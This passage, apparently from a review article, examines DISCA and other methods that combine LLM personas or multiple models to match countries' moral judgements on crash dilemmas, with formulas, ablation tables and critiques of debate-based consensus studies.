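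The score of a shift combines the personas' values with the value for the average:

U(e) = 0.3 × [v(G₁/σ) + v(G₂/σ) + v(G₃/σ) + v(G₄/σ)] / 4 + 0.7 × v(Gₘ/σ)

Because 70 percent of the score depends on staying close to the average, the search rarely moves far from it. DISCA doesn't pick the shift with the highest score, which may owe its place to luck. It takes a weighted average of all 64:

r = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₆₄e₆₄

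The weights add up to 1, and each weight wₖ is proportional to exp(U(eₖ) / 0.5), so shifts with higher scores count for more.

The invented panel from earlier has cohorts with gaps of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3, a pooled persona at 0.2 and a base gap of 1.0. The average of the cohort gaps is 0.2. A shift of +0.2 brings the candidate answer closer to every persona than the base gap was. A shift of −0.2 puts the candidate 0.6 away from the first persona, while the base gap was only 0.4 away. The upward shift gets about 52 percent of the weight of no shift, and the downward one about 42 percent. With many samples, the search settles on a shift of about 0.02, which moves the consensus from 0.20 to 0.22.

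### The reliability gate and the pull of the base model

The search result depends partly on which random shifts came up. DISCA therefore runs the search twice with separate samples, which gives two results, r₁ and r₂. A gate, R, then shrinks their average if they differ:

R = exp(−(r₁ − r₂)² / 0.04)

r* = R × (r₁ + r₂) / 2

If the two results are equal, R is 1 and the correction applies in full. If they differ by 0.2, R is 0.37.

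The researchers motivate the gate with a proof that a noisier panel should get a smaller correction. But the gate measures whether the search gives the same result twice, which is only loosely related to whether the personas agree. Disagreement widens the range of random shifts, which tends to make the two results differ more. The rank correlation between disagreement and R was −0.16 on Qwen2.5-7B and −0.45 on Qwen2.5-14B, the two models for which the researchers saved every intermediate value. The median R was 0.994 on the smaller model and 0.985 on the larger one, so the gate usually changed almost nothing.

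The next step mixes the base gap back in. How much depends on how evenly the search spread its weights:

E = 1 / [64 × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₆₄²)]

E is 1 if all 64 shifts have the same weight and close to 0 if one shift dominates. The mixing weight a is the lower of the two runs' values of E, with a floor of 0.1. If a run's E falls below that floor, DISCA also discards its search result. The score for the dilemma is

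h = a × m + (1 − a) × g₀ + r*

In the invented panel, a is about 0.68, so h = 0.48 and the probability of sparing the boy is 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the plain average and 0.88 for the bare model.

In the blend, the median value of a was 0.64 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.71 on Qwen2.5-14B. At those values, the base gap has about a third of the total weight and each persona about a sixth. The model's own default therefore has roughly twice as much influence on the answer at this stage as the pooled persona, which Dao-Sy and colleagues call the anchor.

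### The country prior

The last step mixes the score with the country prior, d, a running average of the scores for earlier dilemmas from the same country:

f = b × d + (1 − b) × h

After each dilemma, the new prior is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times h. The weight b is 0 for a country's first 50 dilemmas. After that it is

b = 1 − exp(−(t − 50) / 100)

where t is the number of dilemmas the system has already answered for that country. The probability of sparing the boy is sigmoid(f / 0.5).

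The prior outweighs the current dilemma once its weight passes one half, at about the 120th dilemma, and its weight reaches 0.93 by the last. About 90 percent of the prior comes from the latest 22 dilemmas, which mix all six attributes. If the invented panel's dilemma came last and the prior were 0.1, the probability of sparing the boy would fall from 0.72 to 0.56. With the same prior, if the last dilemma were between a child and a dog and the panel's score were a much stronger 2.0, the probability of sparing the child would be only 0.62.

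A prior averaged over unrelated dilemmas can bring a panel closer to human answers, without adding information about the country, by pulling extreme answers toward each other. In another invented case, a panel has a score of 1.2 for sparing humans over pets and −0.6 for sparing more lives over fewer, which gives probabilities of 0.92 and 0.23. People in the country spare humans 80 percent of the time and the larger group 75 percent of the time, so the panel's distance from the human answers on these two attributes is 0.53. If the prior is 0.3, the average of the two scores, and has half the weight, the probabilities become 0.82 and 0.43, and the distance falls to 0.32.

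The prior also makes each answer depend on the order of the questions. A deployed system that receives one question at a time, or questions from many countries at once, would not reproduce the prior's effect. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating the prior once, from a separate set of dilemmas for each country.

### Twenty countries and seven models

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested DISCA on 310 MultiTP dilemmas for each of twenty countries. Five are in the Americas, four in Europe, ten in Asia and one, Ethiopia, in Africa. The method never sees the human answers to the dilemmas, but the researchers chose its settings by trying it on five of the twenty countries. This could make the results look slightly better than they should, though in later checks on three countries, changing any one of the main settings moved the error by less than 0.01.

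The scores below are misalignment scores averaged over the twenty countries with equal weight. Lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Bare model | With DISCA | Reduction | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 0.849 | 0.668 | 21% | 20 |
| Magistral Small | 24 billion | 0.403 | 0.350 | 13% | 16 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 0.454 | 0.346 | 24% | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 0.575 | 0.466 | 19% | 20 |
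| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.453 | 0.362 | 20% | 17 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 3.8 billion | 0.638 | 0.571 | 10% | 17 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 billion | 0.495 | 0.478 | 3% | 14 |

Misalignment fell on every model, by 10 to 24 percent on six of them and by 3 percent on the smallest. The results varied widely between countries. On Phi-4, the error for the United States fell from 0.497 to 0.243, while the error for Iran rose from 0.397 to 0.530. On Qwen2.5-7B, the error for Germany rose from 0.308 to 0.415. The seven models were chosen from a larger set to cover different families, sizes and failures, so their average gain is not an estimate of DISCA's effect on a typical model.

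The researchers highlight that Phi-4 with DISCA comes closer to the human answers than a bare Llama model five times its size. But the bare Llama model did worst of the seven, which makes the comparison less impressive. Even the bare 2-billion-parameter Gemma model came much closer to the human answers than Llama did.

The averages also hide differences between attributes. On Qwen2.5-7B, DISCA cut the average error on social status from 24.6 to 18.7 percentage points and the error on species from 20.4 to 13.3. But it moved both models further from people on whether to spare the young, even though the personas differ in age. The error on age grew from 11.8 to 13.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B and from 15.5 to 24.6 on Qwen2.5-14B.

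Dao-Sy and colleagues also compared DISCA on Phi-4 with other ways of adjusting a model without training it. The best alternative averaged the answers of six demographic personas that contained no survey statistics. It scored 0.364, compared with 0.346 for DISCA (lower is better). The plain average of DISCA's own four personas, without the later steps, scored 0.378. The six-persona method ran as a separate job with a different number of personas, so small differences mean little, but the comparison gives no sign that the survey statistics made the average more accurate.

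### The same answers under different rules

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested the aggregation rule separately from the personas by applying several rules to the same saved outputs from the two Qwen2.5 models. These scores come from a separate set of runs, so they differ slightly from the main results. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B are below.

| Rule | Without the country prior | With the country prior |
|---|---|---|
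| Bare model, read in the same run | 0.4231 | |
| Majority vote | 0.4307 | |
| Mean of gaps | 0.3877 | 0.3530 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.3872 | |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 0.3844 | 0.3500 |
| DISCA | | 0.3563 |

The loss-averse search and the gate do not explain DISCA's lead in the first comparison, where its error was 0.3563 and that of the mean of gaps was 0.3877. DISCA used the country prior in that comparison, and the other rules did not. Adding the prior to the mean of gaps lowered its error by 0.0347, more than the 0.0314 difference between the two methods, which made the simpler rule slightly better than DISCA.

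The pattern was the same on Qwen2.5-14B. DISCA scored 0.3950, the mean of gaps with the prior scored 0.3903, and inverse-variance weighting with the prior scored 0.3839. Inverse-variance weighting of the panel alone, without the prior, scored 0.4281, which left the answers further from people's than those of the bare model, at 0.4032.

DISCA's advantage on the 14B model is also uncertain. It improved scores for 18 of the 20 countries compared with a separate run of the bare model, but for only 10 compared with the bare model's scores from the same run as the personas. In the same-run comparison, the average gain of 0.008 was not statistically significant. The gain on Qwen2.5-7B is more secure, because DISCA still improved scores for 15 countries in that comparison.

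Inverse-variance weighting had the lowest error in both tests, but this is weak support for using it to combine views. This version of the rule estimates how far each persona's answers tend to stray from a hidden consensus and gives more weight to those that stray less. Dao-Sy and colleagues found that the weights often collapsed onto a single persona, because the personas of a country frequently give nearly identical gaps. The rule can then end up following one persona instead of averaging the panel.

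The similarity of the personas also helps explain why the averaging rules get such similar scores. On the two Qwen2.5 models, all four personas favoured the same option in about nine out of ten dilemmas. When a panel is nearly unanimous, the mean of gaps, the mean of probabilities and a weighted mean all give nearly the same answer, so these results do not show which averaging rule would work best for a panel that disagrees deeply. Majority vote did worse, probably because it discards the strength of the personas' views, and the misalignment score penalises all-or-nothing answers.

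### Switching off one step at a time

The researchers also recomputed the headline results with individual steps removed. They had saved the scores for every dilemma, so they did not need to run the models again.

| Model | Mean of gaps | Mean of gaps with prior | DISCA without prior | DISCA without the search correction | Full DISCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.794 | 0.643 | 0.830 | 0.665 | 0.668 |
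| Magistral Small | 0.330 | 0.350 | 0.302 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Phi-4 | 0.378 | 0.344 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.346 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.564 | 0.465 | 0.549 | 0.464 | 0.466 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.373 | 0.338 | 0.389 | 0.359 | 0.362 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.649 | 0.562 | 0.668 | 0.570 | 0.571 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.508 | 0.480 | 0.498 | 0.474 | 0.478 |

The full method does not have the lowest error on any of the seven models. The mean of gaps with the prior has lower error than the full method on five models, the same error on Magistral and slightly higher error on Gemma.

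Removing the loss-averse correction lowered the error on every model, by 0.001 to 0.004. On the two Qwen2.5 models, the correction's median size was only about 1 percent and 0.5 percent of the average persona gap. Switching off only the gate, so that the correction always applied in full, raised the error by 0.0005 to 0.0028. The gate therefore helps, but mainly by limiting a correction that raises the error.

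The panel alone reduced the error on five models and increased it on Phi-3.5 Mini and Gemma. The prior's contribution also varied by model. On Phi-4, DISCA achieved most of its improvement without the prior. On Llama, removing the prior left the error at 0.830, barely below the bare model's 0.849, so the personas contributed little of the reported 21 percent gain.

The exception is Magistral, where the prior made the results worse. DISCA's score rose from 0.302 without the prior, the lowest in the whole replay, to 0.350 with it. This is probably because Magistral already ranked the attributes more as people do. Before any correction, its profile had an average correlation of 0.53 with the human one, compared with 0.35 for the next best model. Pulling the attributes toward a common value helps when a model has exaggerated or reversed the differences between them, but it also shrinks differences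 that a better model has right.

Current evidence doesn't support the original idea behind DISCA, that disagreement among the personas would indicate where the model needs correcting. For each country and attribute, Dao-Sy and colleagues compared the panel's average disagreement with the bare model's distance from the human answer. The correlation was 0.06 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 on Qwen2.5-14B, neither distinguishable from zero. Disagreement may still be a good reason to send a decision to a person, as the researchers recommend for high-impact cases.

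### How much comes from being less confident

A model can lower its misalignment score by giving less extreme answers, so Dao-Sy and colleagues tested how much this alone would lower it. They divided all of the bare model's gaps by the same number and recomputed the scores, without using personas, survey data or a prior. They call the divisor a temperature, and it applies on top of the usual decision temperature of 0.5. With a divisor of 8, a gap of 1.0 gives a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.88.

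| Model | Bare model | Gaps divided by 8 | Full DISCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.849 | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| Magistral Small | 0.403 | 0.363 | 0.350 |
| Phi-4 | 0.454 | 0.381 | 0.346 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.575 | 0.426 | 0.466 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.453 | 0.359 | 0.362 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.638 | 0.520 | 0.571 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.495 | 0.425 | 0.478 |

Dividing by 8 beat DISCA on four of the seven models and improved the other three by less than DISCA did. The comparison favours the divisor in one respect, because the researchers chose it using the human answers, which DISCA never uses. But 8 was the highest value they tried, and the error was still falling there on six of the seven models.

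The check matters because a car that always takes the more probable option would make the same choices before and after the division, even though the score on Gemma improved by 14 percent. A lower misalignment score is not evidence that a system has started to spare different people. DISCA's gains would show a change in moral priorities only if they exceeded what an equally cautious model achieves without personas, and on four models they do not. Dao-Sy and colleagues recommend that future comparisons include a temperature chosen without the human answers.

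### Which countries and personas lose

An average improvement can hide serious harm in a few cases. Dao-Sy and colleagues checked for this in the 40 combinations of the two Qwen2.5 models and the twenty countries. Compared with the separate run of the bare model, the mean of gaps without the prior increased error in 13 of the 40 combinations, by up to 0.143. DISCA increased error in 4, by up to 0.065.

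Here too, much of the difference came from the prior. With the prior, the mean of gaps made 5 combinations worse, and its largest increase was 0.087. DISCA keeps a small advantage, which comes from blending in the base gap. When the researchers removed the search correction and kept the blend, they found the same 4 harmed combinations and almost the same largest increase. In these tests, the model's own default worked as an anchor in the ordinary sense. It limited how far a misleading panel could move the answer, but slightly reduced average accuracy.

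Despite the loss penalty, at least one of the four personas lost in 51 to 53 percent of dilemmas on these two models. The method counts a persona as losing if the answer's gap is further from the persona's gap than the base gap was. Some of these losses are unavoidable. For example, if the base gap is 0.2 and the personas' gaps are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, any increase moves the answer away from the fourth persona and any decrease moves it away from the other three.

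Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest adding an explicit constraint to protect the worst-off persona. A strict version would forbid every loss, so it would keep the bare model's answer whenever the base gap lay between the lowest and highest persona gaps. A designer who distrusts the bare model's answer would have to accept some losses and decide how large they may be.

### Beyond crash dilemmas

The researchers also tried DISCA on other kinds of questions. The questions in NormAd are about whether a described behaviour is socially acceptable in a given country, and the possible answers are yes, no and neutral. GlobalOpinionQA consists of questions from international opinion surveys. For these, the researchers measured how far the model's distribution of answers was from each country's, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

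| Test | Model | Bare model | Averaged personas | DISCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd, accuracy (higher is better) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5543 | 0.5756 | 0.5762 |
| NormAd, accuracy (higher is better) | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.5299 | 0.5497 | 0.5541 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, two answers, distance (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3666 | 0.3585 | 0.3192 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, several answers, distance (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6130 | 0.5692 | 0.5838 |
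| GlobalOpinionQA, several answers, distance (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.6689 | 0.5879 | 0.6111 |

On NormAd, a three-option version of DISCA with no country prior raised accuracy by about two percentage points, but averaging the personas did almost as well. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods differed by 0.0006, less than one question in the set of 622. The panel helped only when the prompt gave no guidance beyond the country's name. When the prompt also stated the relevant value or rule, the bare model usually did best, because general information about a country's values interfered with the specific fact about its customs. Given the rule, for example, the bare Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.7476 and DISCA scored 0.7084.

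The results on GlobalOpinionQA depend on the setup. In the first test, on 969 questions with two possible answers, DISCA came much closer to the survey results than averaging did. But DISCA again had the country prior, which averaging lacked. In the second test, the researchers kept 560 questions with their original answer options and switched the prior off. They also removed questions from the World Values Survey so the personas could not repeat their own source data. Averaging the personas' probabilities then beat DISCA on both models.

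The two tests use different questions and answer formats as well as different priors, so the contrast does not prove that the prior caused the first result. Averaging also has an advantage when the target is a distribution of opinion. If a country is split between three answers, personas who choose different answers produce a split average, while DISCA is designed to produce one compromise. A designer who wants to describe a country's opinions therefore needs a different rule from a designer who has to act on a single decision.

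In a writing test called MAKIEval, the panel chose the best of five short passages. Dao-Sy and colleagues counted the people, places, foods and other items typical of the intended country. When the prompt did not name the country, the passages from Qwen2.5-7B contained 8 such items without the panel, 47 with DISCA and 49 with a plain average of the personas. The personas helped by indicating which country was meant. When the prompt already named it, they interfered, and DISCA reduced the count from 245 to 189.

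DISCA did not beat simple prompting on the two remaining tests. MENAValues compares models with opinion surveys from the Middle East and North Africa. Half of the 14 countries the researchers used have no data in the World Values Survey, so their personas came from a pooled profile of the other seven. The distance from the human answers (lower is better) was 0.6622 with DISCA, 0.6600 for the bare model, and 0.6422 with a prompt that only named the country. On CDEval, which relates a model's choices to published scores for national culture, the average rank correlation was 0.27 for naming the country and 0.13 for DISCA. The model evidently had information about these countries that the ten survey averages left out.

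### No test on frontier models

Dao-Sy and colleagues did not test DISCA on any of the most capable models available. The largest of the seven models they tested was Llama-3.3-70B, and the others had 24 billion parameters or fewer. The benefit of the panel and the prior varied so much among the seven that the results give little basis for predicting what either would do for a much stronger model.

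Part of the difficulty is that DISCA needs a numerical score for each answer option, and some commercial services return only text. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) studied moral judgement using the probabilities of a model's next word, and had to exclude Anthropic's Claude because it does not provide them. The study could include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash only with reasoning switched off, because the researchers could not extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned. DISCA could face the same limit, and a model might give different moral answers when it reasons first.

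Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest estimating the missing scores by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With 100 samples for each of the ten readings, one dilemma would take 1,000 calls to the model. On an open-weight model, where the scores are available directly, DISCA takes three to four times as long as an ordinary answer.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does not need such scores because it compares models' responses with survey answers. It tests four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country, to see whether prompts tailored to a country move the responses toward the answers people there gave. The study covers opinions stated under a national prompt, but does not show how these models would decide a crash dilemma after a panel of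 personas had been combined.

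## Experiments in which several models vote or deliberate

DISCA takes all four of its viewpoints from one model, so a bias in that model can distort every persona. A designer can instead fill the panel with different models, or let the panel members discuss a dilemma before they answer. A formula sets each model's weight when they answer separately, but in a discussion a model's influence depends on how much it changes the others' answers. One model can therefore act as an anchor even if nobody chose it for that role.

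### Weighting models by reliability

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines several models' separate answers on 42,501 everyday conflicts. The conflicts come from Reddit posts, like those that Russo and colleagues used, and GPT-4o mini condensed each one into a neutral summary. Each model scored the narrator's behaviour from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. The prompt described each model as representing a wide range of people's thoughts, so each played something like a population-wide persona.

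The method assumes that every behaviour has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, under each heading. It describes each model with two bell curves, cut off at 0 and 1. One curve shows the scores the model tends to give when the label is "acceptable", and the other shows the scores it gives when the label is "unacceptable". Nobody knows the labels, so the algorithm alternates between estimating them from the curves and refitting the curves to the estimates, until neither changes much. If γ is the probability that a behaviour is acceptable and aₘ is the score from model m, the estimate is

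log[γ / (1 − γ)] = Σ log[fₘ(aₘ | acceptable) / fₘ(aₘ | unacceptable)]

where fₘ is the height of the model's curve at that score. A model has a lot of influence if its two curves are narrow and far apart. If they overlap, its score barely changes the result. This resembles inverse-variance weighting of personas, but here a model's weight depends on how well its scores track the group's verdicts.

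In a panel of four models, the centres of each model's two curves were 0.27 apart for GPT-3.5, 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, 0.20 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.13 for Llama 2 13B, so Llama's curves were the least distinct.

The reliability weights protect the panel against noise. Yuan and colleagues added a fake member that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under a plain average, on all five headings, the fake member agreed with the consensus more than any real model did, because the real models usually gave moderate scores that its extreme answers could outweigh. With the weights, adding the fake member hardly changed the real models' agreement with the consensus.

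The choice of doctrine somewhat affected the consensus. Scores under deontology and utilitarianism had a correlation of 0.55, the lowest of any pair of headings. On everyday conflicts like these, a deontological anchor and a utilitarian anchor would still often reach the same verdict.

### Moving an outlier toward the group

Llama 2 13B's scores differed most from the consensus on deontology and utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues tried to correct this by changing how the model represents those two words. A language model stores each piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers copied the embeddings for the pieces of "deontology" and "utilitarianism" and trained the copies, along with a small extra output layer, to reproduce the consensus. A penalty kept the copies close to the originals, and the rest of the model stayed fixed. They then had the model score the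 conflicts again with the new embeddings.

The table shows the tuned model's agreement with the consensus as an F1 score, which is 100 when all the yes-or-no verdicts match.

| Panel | Tuned model | Heading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Llama | Llama 2 13B | Deontology | 37.7 | 59.0 |
| Claude, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Llama | Llama 2 13B | Utilitarianism | 41.6 | 49.8 |
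| The same four and Moonshot | Llama 2 13B | Deontology | 38.8 | 44.9 |
| The same four and Moonshot | Llama 2 13B | Utilitarianism | 40.8 | 46.7 |
| Four Llama models | Llama 2 7B | Deontology | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Four Llama models | Llama 2 7B | Utilitarianism | 43.1 | 39.1 |

Tuning failed for the all-Llama panel because its members agreed too little to provide a clear target. Yuan and colleagues consider this a strength, because the method does not produce a consensus where none exists.

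Much of the original disagreement came from neutral scores. When the researchers counted these as acceptable instead of unacceptable, Llama 2 13B's agreement in the four-model panel was 56.6 on deontology and 65.6 on utilitarianism before any tuning. Tuning then added 11.5 and 3.0 points, compared with 21.3 and 8.2 under the original rule. The original scoring treats a model that gives neutral answers as an outlier, even though it may understand deontology well.

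### What reliability means when the group defines it

Yuan and colleagues say they are looking for coherence rather than moral truth, and they distinguish a plausible minority view from poor performance. Their formula can't distinguish the two, because it estimates a model's reliability only from how its scores relate to the consensus.

Suppose five models judge ten dilemmas. Each gives scores around 0.8 to behaviour it accepts and around 0.2 to behaviour it rejects, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Three models share one moral outlook and two share another, so the models in each camp always agree among themselves. The two camps agree on six dilemmas and disagree on four. The consensus follows the camp of three each time, and it accepts five behaviours and rejects five, with two of the disputed cases in each set. Refitting the curves gives these values:

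| | Average score when the consensus accepts | Average score when it rejects | Standard deviation | What a score of 0.8 adds to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each majority model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18 |
| Each minority model | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The two minority models started with 40 percent of the votes and now have about 1 percent of the influence. If one majority model joins them on a later dilemma, three of the five models accept the behaviour, but the consensus still rejects it, with 18.7 points in favour and 36 against. The minority models gave scores as consistent as the majority's and lost weight only because they applied a different standard.

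If a minority disagreed with the consensus even more often, rejecting most of what the consensus accepted and accepting most of what the consensus rejected, the order of its two averages would reverse. The formula would then treat the minority's approval as evidence that a behaviour is wrong, which is worse than giving the minority no weight.

The real models' curves overlapped much more than the majority's curves do in this example, so their weights differed less. But the method fits one pair of curves per model for all five headings, so a model that differs from the group only on deontology also loses influence on justice.

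The consensus agreed only modestly with human judgements. On 400 conflicts, it matched people's yes-or-no verdicts 56 percent of the time for deontology and 61 percent for utilitarianism, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Agreement rose to 68 and 78 percent, respectively, on cases that people rated totally moral or totally immoral.

Yuan and colleagues also showed ten conflicts to ten Asian annotators and ten European annotators. Each group gave one verdict per doctrine on each conflict, for a total of 20 verdicts per group. The two groups agreed on 14. The models' consensus matched the Asian group's verdicts on 14 and the European group's on 10. Where the two groups differed, it matched the Asian group on five of the six verdicts. Ten conflicts are too few to show that the models lean toward Asian views in general.

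The consensus also contradicted both groups on five of the 14 verdicts the groups shared. For example, both groups accepted the behaviour of a man who asked to pay only for his own meal after his date said she saw him as a friend, but the models rejected it under both doctrines. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such answers can offer a useful alternative perspective, which may be true, but the answers would be out of place in a population-wide anchor.

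### Discussion among copies of one model

Discussion can produce a consensus that no panel member would have chosen alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested six models: Gemma 3, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model rated how acceptable it was to harm someone for a greater good, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, then each gave a private rating.

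The researchers call a high rating utilitarian. Utilitarianism also requires equal concern for strangers and relatives, but the part most people find objectionable is the willingness to harm one person to help others.

Across all the dilemmas, discussion raised the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by 36 percent. The whole effect came from personal dilemmas, where someone has to harm the victim directly, such as a doctor who could poison a patient who plans to infect other people. In later results on their conference poster, Keshmirian and colleagues reported an 89 percent increase in the odds for these dilemmas. With that increase, a model that exceeds a given rating half the time when working alone would exceed it about 65 percent of the time after discussion. Discussion did not significantly change ratings in impersonal dilemmas, where the same doctor could press a hospital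 override that ends the patient's life.

All six models shifted in the same direction. The odds rose about fivefold for Gemma 3, more than threefold for Qwen3, and roughly twofold for the other four, though GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three or more. Crash dilemmas, in which a car's program decides who dies, seem closer to impersonal dilemmas, so discussion may not have the same effect on them.

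The ratings can climb as the models talk. In one published discussion, two copies of a model consider a parent who must hand over one of two children to be killed, or lose both. They first rate handing over one child at 2 and 3. Each then praises the other's reasoning, adds a consideration such as the parent's lack of free choice, and raises its rating. Both reach 6 by the end, and one goes up to 7 in private. The facts of the case never change, and neither copy argues for a lower rating.

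No averaging rule could have produced this result, because an average of 2 and 3 cannot be higher than 3. A panel that discusses a dilemma can therefore reach a utilitarian consensus even if it has no utilitarian persona and no member starts with a utilitarian answer. Copies of a model are likely to find the same arguments convincing, and when one copy repeats another's argument, their agreement can look like independent support.

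The cause of the shift is still unclear. Human groups also become more accepting of such harm after discussion, and recent research attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the models differed from people and from each other, with some becoming less sensitive to moral rules and others more willing to act whenever action brought a benefit. An early version of the paper also reports greater impartiality in groups, but its separate results for each model show no significant increase in impartiality, and five of the six models show a greater willingness to cause harm. Features of language that predict utilitarian judgements in people, such as emotional or abstract wording, did not explain the models' shift.

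The make-up of the group can reverse the effect. According to the poster, pairs of copies of the same model moved toward utilitarian answers by 0.29 on the log-odds scale, while pairs of different models moved away from them by 0.30. But pairs of models of different sizes moved toward them by 1.40, so mixing models does not always prevent a shift toward utilitarian answers.

The researchers also told some agents to reason as utilitarians and others to follow deontology. Two deontological agents became more utilitarian during discussion, by 0.377, while a utilitarian paired with a deontologist became less utilitarian, by 0.323 on average. The mixed pair probably started from a much higher rating, so these shifts don't show that adding a utilitarian persona makes the final answer less utilitarian. They do suggest that a panel needs an agent that argues the other side, since even two agents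 told to follow moral rules drifted away from them.

### Which personas win a debate

The agents in most of these discussions had no personal traits. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave each agent a detailed persona and had it debate an agent that disagreed. They used 131 dilemmas about relationships on which human annotators were evenly split, and 500 personas that varied in age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Agents rated who was to blame on a scale from 1 (the author of the story) to 5 (the other people involved). The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

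Ideology and personality changed the first judgement most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most. Conscientious personas were harsh, while open and agreeable ones were lenient. Age, gender and country had smaller effects, and social class had no significant effect in the main results. This fits Russo and colleagues' finding that value profiles help a model more than demographic profiles do.

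The personas rarely changed which side a model blamed overall. With every model except Qwen3, all groups of personas blamed the author more than people did. Answers given without a persona were not consistently closer to a neutral midpoint. Without one, GPT-4o blamed the author less than it did with any persona, whereas Llama and Qwen3 blamed the author more. Reversing the order of the two options moved Llama's average from 2.71 to 3.05, which removed its bias against the author. A designer should therefore check for order effects before attributing a small change to a persona.

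When two personas disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds. Liu and colleagues measured how often a debate ended in agreement and, when it did, how often a persona's original answer prevailed. Open and agreeable personas reached agreement more often but were easier to persuade. Personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion reached agreement less often, but when they did, their original answer was more likely to prevail.

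Libertarian personas did better than authoritarian ones, which had longer debates and reached fewer agreements. The paper is less clear about which libertarians did best. It describes the libertarian right as especially persuasive in one passage and the libertarian left as most effective in another.

These findings suggest that two anchor personas with the same moral doctrine could affect a debate differently if one prompt describes a warm, curious person and the other a stubborn one. The agents' confidence also rose during debates whether or not they changed their minds, so a confident final answer is not a sign that the better argument won.

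### When debate replaces five views with one

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues tested discussion among language models on the Moral Machine's own dilemmas. The manuscript, from Groningen in the Netherlands, is undated but cites work from September 2025. It names no journal or conference, so its results should count as preliminary.

Five models (Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek) voted privately on 1,000 crash dilemmas. When they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and debated for up to five rounds. By the end, they agreed unanimously on 947 dilemmas. The average distance between the models' preferences and people's across nine attributes rose from 0.209 for the private votes to 0.315 for the collective decisions. The researchers call this change norm collapse because the debates replaced graded preferences with simple rules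 such as "always save humans".

The comparison is weak because the first figure pools all 5,000 private votes, while the second uses one verdict per dilemma. If four models out of five always spare the human, the pooled votes favour the human 80 percent of the time, but a majority vote does so every time, even without discussion. The table separates the effect of majority voting from that of discussion for four attributes. The numbers are AMCEs, so 0 means no preference. The majority column is an estimate based on the models' private preferences and assumes independent votes. If the votes are correlated, the true figures would be closer to the average.

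| Preference | People | Average of private votes | Majority of private votes (estimate) | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| High status over low status | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Young over elderly | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

A simple majority vote could have produced nearly the same extreme results as the debate on species and number of lives, so reducing five votes to one verdict may explain most of the collapse on these attributes. However, the debate weakened the preference for high-status people, whereas a vote would probably have strengthened it. This moved the results further from human answers, though many people would consider the change an improvement. Todorov and colleagues decline to call the collective decisions morally worse.

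The overall figures also include a strange result. People moderately prefer to spare pedestrians who cross legally, but the reported numbers imply that the models preferred to spare jaywalkers, and did so more strongly after the debate. The researchers may have miscoded this attribute. If it is excluded, the average distance still rises, from 0.14 to 0.23.

The debates did change the models' individual votes. In an analysis that controlled for the model, the type of dilemma and the length of the arguments, a model that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote as one in the majority. Qwen3 started closest to human preferences, at a distance of 0.111, but changed its vote in 34 percent of dilemmas and finished at 0.320. Grok changed its vote in only 10 percent.

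Todorov and colleagues conclude that stubborn models such as Grok can anchor a discussion around extreme positions. The species results fit this account, since Grok always spared humans and the others nearly always did by the end. On age, however, Grok's preference for the young fell from 0.57 to 0.29 as it moved toward the group. Stubbornness seems to give a model the most influence when the majority already leans toward its position.

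### Voting, discussion and the choice of anchor

Separate votes record disagreement, which a designer can use to decide when a person should take over. In the Groningen experiment, the models disagreed in their private votes on 636 of the 1,000 dilemmas, but only 53 were still unresolved after the debates. If the designer sends a human only the cases still disputed after debate, the human won't see the other 583, which look unanimous even though at least one model originally chose the other option.

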